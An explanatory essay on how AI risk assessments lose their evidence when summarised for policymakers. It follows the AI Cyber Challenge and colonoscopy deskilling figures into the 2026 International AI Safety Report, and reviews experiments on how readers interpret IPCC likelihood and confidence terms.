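# Communicating AI Risk Assessments to Policymakers: What Happens to the Evidence

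## What an assessment tells policymakers and how its evidence gets lost

Governments deciding what to do about artificial intelligence usually work from assessments, in which experts review the existing studies on a question and state a joint judgment, rather than from the research itself. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have written assessments for decades. Researchers have tested how readers interpret the probability words, confidence ratings and charts in them, and readers often understand something different from what the writers meant. Assessments of AI are newer, and the evidence they rely on is more recent and goes out of date faster.

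### From a hacking contest to a headline

In August 2025 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the results of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. Each of the seven finalist teams had built an automated system that searches open-source programs for security flaws and writes repairs. The organisers had planted flaws in the programs so they could count what the systems missed. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first said that 70 flaws had been planted, which put the detection rate at 77%, but later corrected the number to 63, which raised the rate to 86%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

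Early news coverage included details of the test set-up. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported that the finalists together had found 77% of the 70 bugs that the organisers had injected into a sandbox.

Six months later, the International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeated the figure. The body of its chapter on cyberattacks states that one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had introduced, although that was the pooled score of seven systems. The box of key information that opens the chapter describes the planted flaws as "vulnerabilities in real software" and places the agent that found them in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams.

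DARPA's final had seven teams, so the ranking must come from somewhere else. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest that matches it. Their group, Palisade Research, ran the contest over 48 hours in March 2025 with the training platform Hack The Box. The best AI team came 20th of 403 registered teams, just inside the top 5%. Only 158 teams solved any puzzles, however, and 20th place among those is in the top 13%. The organisers also picked puzzles that an agent could solve without contacting other machines, and set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half. The likeliest explanation is that somebody merged the two contests while shortening the chapter.

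After that, the two halves appeared separately. The executive summary gives only the 77%, now described as a share of the flaws "present in real software". That share cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws real software contains. The press release (PR Newswire, 2026) gives only the ranking, with an AI agent in the top 5% of teams in "a major cybersecurity competition". ComplexDiscovery, a site for legal and information professionals, reported that AI systems "now discover 77% of software vulnerabilities in competitive settings". Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank summary, described agents reaching the top 5% in competitions, although the result came from one agent in one contest. TechInformed covered the same chapter under a headline about AI still being unable to carry out reliable end-to-end attacks without humans.

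In the contest, seven specialist teams, whose systems could read the source code and use conventional security tools, found most of the flaws of the kinds that the organisers chose to plant. Bengio and colleagues caution, a page or so earlier, that results from tests with visible source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot see it. A minister who reads only the executive summary could reasonably conclude that an attacker with one AI agent can find three quarters of the holes in a hospital's software.

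### Assessments, studies and advocacy

A single study reports what one team found with one method. The writers of an assessment have to weigh many studies, including ones that conflict, and judge how far the evidence as a whole justifies a conclusion. Advocates, by contrast, start from a policy and gather the evidence that favours it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes the ideal assessment as policy-relevant but policy-neutral, meaning that experts address the choices governments face without prescribing any of them.

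Neutrality is hard to maintain because the choice of subject and tone already favors one side. The Irish representative on the panel advising the 2024 interim version of the AI report recorded a dissent, objecting that its tone was too negative. Critics of climate assessments have made the opposite complaint, that political compromise made the predicted impacts too mild.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses research on climate change in cycles that typically take five to seven years. Scientists write its full reports, and representatives of 195 governments then approve each summary for policymakers line by line.

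The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. People nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writing team made the final decisions about the text.

The United Nations also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has members from all five UN regions and covers the technology's opportunities as well as its risks. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.

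Who controls a report's text affects how its findings can become distorted. Governments can hold up an IPCC sentence until its wording satisfies them, which takes time and involves some bargaining over substance. The AI report needs no such approval and can be published every year. But the meaning of the 77% figure changed within a single document written by one team, without pressure from any government.

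### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that an event or outcome occurs. Confidence is how far the evidence for a finding and the agreement among its sources justify relying on it. The two vary independently.

Suppose a coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses. The likelihood of heads on the next toss is 50%, with high confidence. A second coin comes from a stranger who may have weighted it, in a direction nobody can guess. The best estimate for heads is again 50%, but confidence is low. Now suppose both coins land heads on each of their next ten tosses. If every degree of bias was considered equally likely at the start, the new estimate is the total number of heads plus one, divided by the total number of tosses plus two. That gives 5,011 out of 10,012, or 50.05%, for the first coin and 11 out of 12, or 92%, for the second.

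Both coins started at 50%, but the same new evidence left the estimate for one unchanged and moved the other by 42 percentage points. A policymaker who hears only "50%" cannot tell which coin the estimate resembles, or whether another study would be worth the money and the delay. The IPCC uses one fixed vocabulary for likelihood and another for confidence.

In writing about AI, the state of the evidence is easily confused with the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" means that the evidence was inconclusive, and it gives no probability. Some readers will take it to mean that the models probably can help, and others that testing found nothing.

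### Four kinds of loss

A finding can reach a policymaker without the size of the probability, the strength of the evidence, the conditions under which it holds, or the disagreement among experts. A medical example from the same 2026 report shows how all four can be lost. Bengio and colleagues write that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it.

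*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study behind that sentence, by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that flags suspicious tissue on the video image. The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

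That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the starting rate. A reader who takes "dropped by 6%" literally would expect a fall from 28.4% to about 26.7%, which is less than a third of the measured fall.

The evidence is also weaker than the unqualified sentence suggests. The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors over two three-month periods, without random assignment. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Changes in the mix of patients or the season could explain part of it.

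The doctors were experienced specialists in one country, and their software does a single job, but the sentence appears in a passage about everyday chatbot use and critical thinking. Bengio and colleagues add at the end of the paragraph that this research is at an early stage. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quoted the 6 percent on its own as an example of AI's effect on human autonomy.

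*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) later found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian doctors. The trial covered 5,013 examinations before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. Among the experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% before the software to 27.2% after its removal, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial does not by itself refute the Polish result. It had only six experienced doctors and measured a different outcome, and the two studies' confidence intervals overlap, so a modest decline would fit both. Bengio's team could not have cited a June 2026 trial in February, but they could have told readers that they were relying on one small study that the next might overturn.

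The need to be brief only partly explains why these details get lost. The sentence "In one small before-and-after study in Poland, doctors working without AI found adenomas about a fifth less often" keeps the study's size, design and location, and it is no longer than the original sentence.

### What researchers measure in readers

Researchers testing a way of presenting risk may measure any of several outcomes. Comprehension is whether readers recovered the intended meaning. Testers ask readers what probability a sentence conveys, or what conclusion it supports, and compare the answer with what was meant. Felt understanding is the reader's sense of having understood. Trust is how far readers are prepared to rely on the message or the people behind it. Willingness to act is whether they would back a measure, pay for it or change their behavior.

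A format can improve one of these and harm another. Suppose officials read the executive summary's sentence about the 77%, and a tester then asks them what share of the flaws in their own department's software a similar agent would find. The correct answer is that the contest doesn't provide that figure. An official who promptly answers "about three quarters" has a strong feeling of understanding but has failed on comprehension. Adding the missing conditions would probably raise comprehension, but it might well leave the same official feeling less sure and less inclined to fund a response. So a trial in which readers rate a chart as clearer is poor evidence that they read it correctly.

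More trust or more readiness to act is not always an improvement either. An assessment deserves trust only as far as its evidence supports it, and someone who fully understands a risk may still decline to act because the remedy costs too much. An advocate can fairly judge a leaflet by how many people it persuades, but the writers of an assessment have to put comprehension first because the decision belongs to the reader.

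### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act on AI before the evidence is clear may entrench rules that do not work or do harm. Those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime and act too late. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same problem.

Direct evidence is slow to come for several reasons. Companies hold much of the data on what their models can do and how people use them, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and a good deal of important research appears outside peer review. When cyberattacks increase, the cause may be AI, or defenders may have become better at spotting attacks. Experiments on weapons could break national law or international treaties, so researchers substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Some feared events, such as people permanently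 losing control of an AI system, have never happened, so there are no cases to count.

Assessors therefore rely on laboratory tests, modelling and expert judgment. Laboratory results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. Petrov and Volkov describe a model that had scored 40% on a hacking benchmark. In five weeks, they and their colleagues raised its score to 92% by changing the software around it. Results can also change as models improve. Early trials of whether AI helps people with harmless stand-ins for weapons work found small effects or none. A more recent trial, on models without safeguards, found that AI helped substantially. For the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues used forecasts they developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that range from stagnation to faster progress.

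Such evidence can go out of date quickly, as hacking shows. The 2026 report, which drew on work published before December 2025, stated that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By July 2026, models were outgrowing the benchmarks for hacking, weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). In December, two OpenAI models solved the hardest cyberattack test that Britain's AI Security Institute had designed so far, one of them in just over five hours without human help. The institute, which also provides the 2026 report's secretariat, admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*).

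So a summary of AI evidence has to include the date along with the other conditions on the findings. It has to report low confidence with the same care. Limited evidence of a danger describes the state of the research, and a government that takes it to mean the danger is small ends up waiting without having considered whether it should.

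## How readers interpret the IPCC's likelihood words

The IPCC expresses likelihood in seven phrases, each assigned a range of probabilities. Its authors adopted the scale for the third assessment in 2001 and widened most of the ranges for the fourth in 2007. In the table below, the 2001 ranges come from *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003). The current ranges follow the IPCC's 2010 guidance to authors, as listed in the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

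| Phrase | Range in 2001 | Present range |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–99% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–90% | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not (2001: "medium likelihood") | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 1–10% | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (2001: "extremely unlikely") | under 1% | 0–1% |

In 2001 the IPCC's probability bands did not overlap, so each probability had one phrase. Now they do, and an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A reader who sees "likely" has to guess whether the writers meant any probability from 66% upwards or deliberately avoided "very likely". The 2007 report also used "more likely than not" for anything over 50%. The IPCC's guidance has since moved that phrase to a footnote, and *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues for bringing it back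 because courts use the same standard.

### Why the IPCC chose words

Patt and Schrag give two reasons for the choice. First, experts who cannot agree on a number can often agree on a word, and without the word they might omit the outcome. Patt had earlier found that large consensus assessments were less likely than small ones to discuss the rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, an improbable event with enormous consequences. Second, many people feel they understand words better than percentages, especially for events that can happen only once. Researchers can estimate a traveller's chance of catching malaria from how many past travellers caught it, but they have no record of past centuries like this one from which to estimate the chance of metres of sea-level rise.

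A background paper by Moss and Schneider had advised the IPCC to give probabilities in both words and numbers, and to explain where each uncertainty came from. According to *Communicating uncertainty* (Patt and Dessai, 2005), many IPCC authors did not follow this advice, perhaps because the guidance was unclear. They used the words in the text and defined them once, near the front of the report. This works only if readers look up the definitions, remember them and put aside what the words ordinarily mean to them.

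### A hurricane and a snow flurry

In ordinary speech, a probability word also carries some information about how bad the event would be. Patt and Schrag tested whether this would interfere with the IPCC's scale. In 2001 they gave 152 science undergraduates at Boston University one of four short surveys. Half the students played television forecasters who knew that an event had a 10% chance, and they picked one of the scale's seven phrases to describe it. The others played viewers who heard that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and picked one of the seven probability ranges. In each group, the event was a hurricane that could devastate Boston for half the students and a few snow flurries in early September for the rest.

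Forecasters used stronger language for the hurricane than for the flurries. "Unlikely" was their most common choice for both events, but more of them chose "medium likelihood", "likely" or "very likely" for the hurricane. Viewers gave the hurricane a lower probability, most often choosing 1–10% for it and 10–33% for the flurries.

In conversation, these habits roughly cancel out, since the speaker exaggerates serious dangers and the listener allows for it. The IPCC's rules prevent the exaggeration by requiring authors to use the same phrase for a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of a nuisance. Readers who still allow for exaggeration will underestimate the chance of catastrophe, and Patt and Schrag concluded that policy could then respond too weakly to the worst outcomes.

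The experiment only partly supports that conclusion. "Unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" covers both 1–10% and 10–33%, so the typical answers for the hurricane and the flurries were both correct on the IPCC's scale. The students may also have been judging how rare the events were rather than how serious. Patt and Schrag cite an experiment by Weber and Hilton, who asked what number a doctor had in mind when mentioning a "slight chance" of warts, ulcers or cancer. People gave lower numbers for the more serious illnesses, apparently because they assumed those were rarer. When told that all the illnesses were equally common, people gave estimates that rose with severity and fell only once the illness became life-threatening.

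Professionals shift the meaning of likelihood words in the same way as the student forecasters. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) covered 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland, 10 of whom took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought the word fitted a case where 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The forecasters may have been judging by mountaineers' standards, under which a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high.

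### Words alone and words with numbers

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the scale on sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. The 223 paid volunteers came from the University of Illinois community, and about 60% were students. Each read 13 sentences containing a likelihood phrase. They used a slider to mark the probability they thought the IPCC authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant.

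One group saw only the sentences, like readers who had missed the definitions. Another could click to open the IPCC's table at any time. The remaining two groups read the sentences in a verbal-numerical format, with a range printed beside the phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". One of these groups saw the official ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

Letting people open the table with a click helped little. Excluding "more likely than not", about 6% of the ranges people gave without the table fell wholly inside the official ones, against 13.5% with it. Printing the numbers in the sentence helped more. The share of best estimates outside the official range was 53% in the two groups whose sentences left out the numbers and 41% in the two whose sentences included them. Fewer people in the latter groups put the phrases in the wrong order, for instance by rating "likely" above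 "very likely", although half still did so at least once.

Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson later repeated the test in an international survey, published in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, reports almost 11,000 valid responses. One group read eight IPCC sentences with the IPCC's conversion table available, and 27% of its answers fell inside the official range. When the other group read the same sentences with the ranges printed in the text, the share was 40%. The table gives the results for each phrase. The typical readings are medians from the 2009 experiment, and the shares are from the international survey.

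| Phrase | Official range | Typical reading, words only | Typical reading, range printed | Answers in range, words only | Answers in range, range printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

The gains were largest for the two extreme phrases, where the share of correct answers roughly doubled. Printed ranges also led readers of different languages to interpret the phrases more similarly. This matters because the IPCC reports to 195 governments, and translation adds to misunderstanding. *Lost in Translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's ranges than British readers' were.

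Comparing scores across phrases is of limited use because the ranges differ in width. The range for "likely" is 34 points wide and the range for "very likely" only 10, so someone moving the slider at random would hit the first about a third of the time and the second about a tenth of the time. The 38% score for "likely" is therefore hardly better than guessing. Scoring by range is also crude because it treats a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 89% as just as wrong as one who takes it to mean 40%.

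Even with the range printed in the sentence, 60% of answers fell outside it. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some people may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answers, although the instructions stressed that the question was about what the authors meant. Somebody who reads "very likely (greater than 90%)" and answers 75% has probably understood the phrase and doubts the claim. This makes the international survey a weaker measure of how badly people misread the words. It weakens the case for printing numbers much less, because the researchers assigned people to the formats at random, so doubters should have been about equally common in both groups. In the 2009 experiment, people who worried more about the environment gave higher values for "very likely", but attitudes made no consistent difference to the other phrases.

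Another objection is that numbers make a rough judgment look exact. That is fair for a single figure such as 87%, but the verbal-numerical format prints only a range the IPCC has already committed to, and 66–100% hardly looks exact. Budescu and colleagues thought vagueness was the bigger danger. A quarter of their participants read "very likely" as under 70%, in a sentence about past temperatures whose authors can hardly have meant so low a figure. The researchers proposed that IPCC authors narrow the printed range where the evidence allows, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". Participants who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges of their own for "very likely", typically 11 points wide, against 23 for those who saw the official ones.

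Smithson, a co-author of the 2014 survey, raised a harder problem in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, a post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World. If a report puts a probability between 10% and 90%, every expert may be unsure across that whole range, or some may say 10% and others 90%. A government would want to know which, but neither the range nor a likelihood word alone shows this.

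### The pull towards 50%

In all 25 samples, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. For probable events, this error makes the danger look smaller. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of people in the international survey took "very likely" to mean around 70%. The error also makes improbable events look more likely than the IPCC believes. In the 2009 experiment, the typical reader who was not given numbers put both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" at 33%.

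The answers spread towards the middle partly because the scale stops at zero. A reader who is unsure what "very unlikely" means cannot guess below that, so nearly all the room for error lies upwards. But this can't explain the median of 33%, which means that half the participants answered 33% or higher.

The wording of the sentences may have contributed to the overestimates. To balance the experiment, the researchers replaced "likely" and "very likely" with "unlikely" and "very unlikely" in four of the 13 sentences. Three of the sentences contained a double negative, such as a statement that it is unlikely that something has not happened, which may have confused some participants. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, which counts against this explanation. But in two British experiments from 2025 with plainer sentences, people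 put "unlikely" at 19% and 24% on average, within the official range. The evidence that readers overestimate "very unlikely" events is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overestimate "unlikely" ones.

### What a misreading costs

Suppose a severe flood would cost a town $200 million, and a $40 million barrier would remove the risk entirely. An assessment calls such a flood "very unlikely" during the barrier's lifetime. On expected loss alone (the probability of a flood multiplied by the damage), the barrier is worth building if the chance of a flood is above 20%, because 20% of $200 million is $40 million.

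The IPCC defines the phrase as a probability of at most 10%, so the expected loss is at most $20 million and the planner should not build the barrier. A planner who reads the phrase as 33%, as the typical participant did in 2009, calculates an expected loss of $66 million and builds it. The town then spends $40 million to avoid an expected loss of at most $20 million. When the range was printed beside the phrase, the typical reading was 17%. That is still too high, but it gives an expected loss of $34 million, so the planner correctly decides not to build.

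The same error matters less at the other end of the scale. If the flood is "very likely", the expected loss is at least $180 million. Reading the phrase as 86% gives $172 million, and reading it as 70%, as most people did in the international survey, gives $140 million. The planner builds the barrier in all three cases, and would make the wrong decision only if the barrier's cost fell between the planner's estimate of the expected loss and the true figure.

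Budescu has stressed the danger that readers will underrate climate change. That is the right worry for the report's central findings, most of which concern probable events. For rare disasters, readers' tendency to interpret the likelihood words as closer to 50% would lead to overspending, unless they also discount severe events in the way Patt and Schrag described. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger for a given disaster.

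The official definition also leaves the planner with a good deal of doubt. "Very unlikely" covers both a flood with a 1% chance and an expected loss of $2 million and one with a 10% chance and an expected loss of $20 million. To decide whether to build a $10 million barrier, the planner would have to ask the authors for a narrower range.

### A scale built from readers' own usage

Printing numbers requires readers to change how they understand the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tried changing the ranges to match how readers already understood the words. They used the international survey's American sample, about 340 people who had said what each of the four common phrases meant to them outside any sentence.

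The researchers drew the boundaries between phrases in two ways. In the simpler one, they plotted participants' best estimates for two neighbouring phrases and put the boundary where the two curves crossed. In the other, they also used the lowest and highest values each participant would accept to score how well a probability fits a phrase. The score rises in a straight line from 0 at the participant's lowest value to 1 at the best estimate, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the highest value. If someone says that "unlikely" runs from 10% to 40% and is best at 20%, both 15% and 30% score 0.5. The researchers averaged these scores over all participants and assigned each probability to the phrase with the highest average.

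| Phrase | IPCC | From best estimates | From fit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues then took the British and Australian answers to the IPCC sentences and calculated the share that fell inside each scale's ranges. The two new scales averaged 40% and 43%. The IPCC's own scale reached 27% in Britain and 25% in Australia, even though participants could consult it while they answered.

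A scale can do better in such a comparison just by having wider ranges. The four new ranges together cover every probability from 0 to 100%, so random answers would fall in the right one 25% of the time on average, compared with about 22% for the IPCC's four ranges. Width accounts for only about 3 points of the roughly 15-point gap, so the new boundaries do follow ordinary usage better.

Either set of new ranges would still be awkward to adopt. Both would allow an event with a 45% chance, which will probably not happen, to be called "likely". The study covered only four of the seven phrases, and a full scale would need room in the middle for "about as likely as not". Budescu's 2016 paper gave 60–85% as an example range for "likely", with no overlap between neighbouring phrases. The strongest objection is that physical scientists often have evidence for a probability above 90%, which "very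 likely" would no longer convey if it began at 65% or 75%. Readers would also have to remember that "very likely" meant something weaker in a new report than in the 2021 one. Printing the range raised the share of correct answers to about the same level, 40%, without changing the meaning of any earlier report.

### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Readers can understand the probability a phrase stands for and still take away the wrong impression. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people to compare phrases for about the same probability. "There is a small probability" draws attention to the chance that the event will happen, and "unlikely" to the chance that it won't. In the first experiment, 301 British residents chose an ending for a sentence about a possible flood.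 After "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% chose a reason against flooding, such as distance from the river, compared with 21% after "there is a small possibility". On average, people gave probabilities between 15% and 19% for each of the four phrases tested.

The participants also imagined a televised panel discussion in which a climate scientist says that it is "unlikely" that temperatures will rise by 3 degrees. 53% said the scientist probably did not agree with the rest of the panel, compared with 26% when the scientist spoke of "a small probability". A likely reason is that people often say "unlikely" when they are contradicting somebody.

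The fifth experiment attributed the forecast to the IPCC instead of the panel. About 800 people, matched to the British population by gender, age and political preference, each read one of four versions and estimated how many of 100 scientists would agree with it.

| Wording of the forecast | Scientists expected to agree, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unlikely that warming will reach 3 °C | 42 |
| A small probability that it will | 59 |
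| A 10–33% probability that it will | 62 |
| Likely that it will not | 40 |

Rewording the sentence as "likely not", which keeps to the IPCC's vocabulary, therefore didn't help. A numerical range alone did as well as the positive phrase. No version combined "unlikely" with its range, so the experiment did not test whether adding the range would offset the word's effect.

An IPCC likelihood statement is a joint judgment of its authors, so a reader who thinks most scientists would reject it has made an important mistake. The effect has limits, though, and people were no more worried by one version than by another. In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, the gap in perceived agreement appeared for a forecast based on low emissions, which predicted less warming than people expected, but was too small to detect for one based on high emissions. It was not significant for winter rainfall. Juanchich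 and colleagues also leave open whether the effect holds for climate scientists and policymakers, who write and use the summaries. They add that "unlikely" is sometimes the right word, for example to say that current climate change is unlikely to be natural.

News coverage went further than the results. Euronews (2025) reported that the IPCC's wording might be eroding public trust in science, but the experiments measured how much agreement and evidence people thought lay behind a forecast.

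### Whether officials read the words better

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but the IPCC writes for governments. After critics raised this problem with the Boston students, Patt and Dessai interviewed 123 randomly chosen attendees at the UN climate conference in Milan in December 2003, including national delegates, researchers, campaigners and journalists. They used the same design but chose events to suit this audience. The serious event was avalanches that would destroy several hundred Alpine towns and resorts, and the mild one was mosquitoes spreading uphill.

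The answers leaned the same way as the students' but less strongly, and the difference between the two events was not statistically significant. With only about 30 people for each version of the question, the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The conference participants were no more accurate than the students. Patt and Dessai converted each answer to the midpoint of its range, so an even split between the two correct answers would have averaged 13.5%. The students averaged 20.3% and the conference participants 29.2%, both too high. The 75 of the 123 participants who had read at least part of the IPCC's 2001 report or its summary were the least likely to answer correctly, though the difference could have been due to chance. There was no sign that reading the report, which includes a table of definitions, had taught them the scale.

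*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports interviews with 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them negotiators and eight of them heads of delegation. The experiment concerned charts, not likelihood words, but the interviewers first asked for the probability of each of four outcomes for global warming by 2100: under 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C and over 4 °C. One of the four has to happen, so the answers should add up to 100%, yet only 18% of participants gave answers that did. A group of 113 business students who had spent months preparing for a mock negotiation did about equally well, and other researchers have found similar errors among doctors, lawyers and options traders. Printed ranges will therefore not remove every difficulty, since many officials who can read one probability correctly will still struggle to combine several.

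Smithson wrote on Shaping Tomorrow's World that the IPCC amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 experiment. But it still expressed likelihood mainly in words, and when the 2014 survey appeared, the definitions were still usually in an appendix. Two Indians who helped write that year's IPCC report on limiting emissions had different views on changing this. Shreekant Gupta told Verma and colleagues that the IPCC would do well to consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath thought a change was unlikely, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and none had raised a serious objection.

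A lack of complaints is weak evidence that delegates understood the words. People tend to assume that others use a phrase as they do, so a delegate who reads "very likely" as 70% has no reason to object. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed the same experiments for its 2019 *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* and found that the literature consistently criticised using words alone. Neither conference survey compared words alone with words and ranges, so neither shows whether delegates benefit from the printed numbers as much as the public does.

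## The IPCC's confidence levels and the sea-level caveat

Alongside its likelihood terms, the IPCC uses five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". In its guidance for the 2007 report, each level still stood for odds, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance. The IPCC decided in 2010 to draft new guidance, partly to distinguish its scales better, according to its *Annex A* (2017). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set the rules that IPCC authors still used for the 2021 report.

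### From evidence to a confidence level

Authors begin with two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Several independent lines of good research that point the same way count as robust evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues give much less guidance on judging agreement.

The two ratings make a grid of nine cells, and what authors may print depends on the cell.

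| Agreement | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
| Medium | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
| Low | The two ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

Where the table has "if possible", authors who can neither assign a confidence level nor quantify the uncertainty report only the ratings for evidence and agreement, as in "robust evidence, medium agreement". The two conflicting studies of whether AI erodes doctors' skill at colonoscopy would fall near the bottom left of the table, so a team following the rules would probably report "limited evidence, low agreement" without a confidence level.

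No formula converts a combination of evidence and agreement into a confidence level. Confidence should rise with both, but two teams may assign different levels to the same combination, and each has to explain its choice in the chapter. Authors should reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern. They may state findings with overwhelming support as facts, without a qualifier. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down a private judgment before the team discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

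Authors may add a likelihood only if they know enough about the quantity. If they know that warming will reduce a harvest but not by how much, they can only state their confidence in the direction of the change. If studies support a range for the loss, authors should attach a likelihood to it where they can. When they can work out a probability from repeated observations, many model runs or a survey of experts, they give the likelihood, and their confidence in it should be high or very high. They then need not print the confidence level, so "likely" on its own implies at least high confidence, which few readers would guess.

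When confidence is lower, the IPCC states both the likelihood and the confidence level. The 2013 report did so for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It rated a value of 1.5 to 4.5 °C likely (high confidence), a value below 1 °C extremely unlikely (high confidence) and a value above 6 °C very unlikely, meaning a chance of no more than 10% (medium confidence).

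Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". This may seem odd to anyone who regards a probability as a degree of belief, since on that view being very confident in a finding means giving it a high probability. But the coin that a stranger may have weighted shows why a probability alone is not enough. Authors also may not describe such a case as "about as likely as not", because the rules don't allow them to use that phrase to express ignorance.

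### How authors and readers handle the scales

*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of scientists who were working on IPCC reports. Of the 346 people who opened the survey, many skipped questions. The confidence levels they chose for seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement rose with both, as the rules intend. But only 12% declined to give a level when evidence and agreement were both at their lowest, the one combination for which the rules call for reporting the evidence and agreement ratings alone.

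The experts then gave a probability range for phrases that combined the scales. Kause and colleagues counted a range as accurate if it fell within the official range.

| Phrase | Official range | Experts' ranges inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

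The official probability range for a likelihood term is the same at every confidence level. The experts, who write the reports, nevertheless gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when they saw "medium confidence".

This is partly reasonable. Someone who learns that a probability rests on middling evidence has good reason to hedge before betting on it. The scoring was also strict, since a range of 60–90% for "likely" counted as a miss. Many of the experts may also have been new to IPCC work. But if writers have already softened "very likely" to "likely" because the evidence is thin, a reader who softens it again counts the same doubt twice.

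Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which some IPCC authors treated the scales as interchangeable, while others took confidence to be a separate judgment on the quality of a likelihood estimate. In the survey, 81% of physical scientists said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 53% of social scientists, although only 16 physical scientists answered. According to a recent preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, confidence statements often come from expert judgment rather than a repeatable process. For research on how past climate policies performed, the preprint proposes deriving the ratings from systematic reviews.

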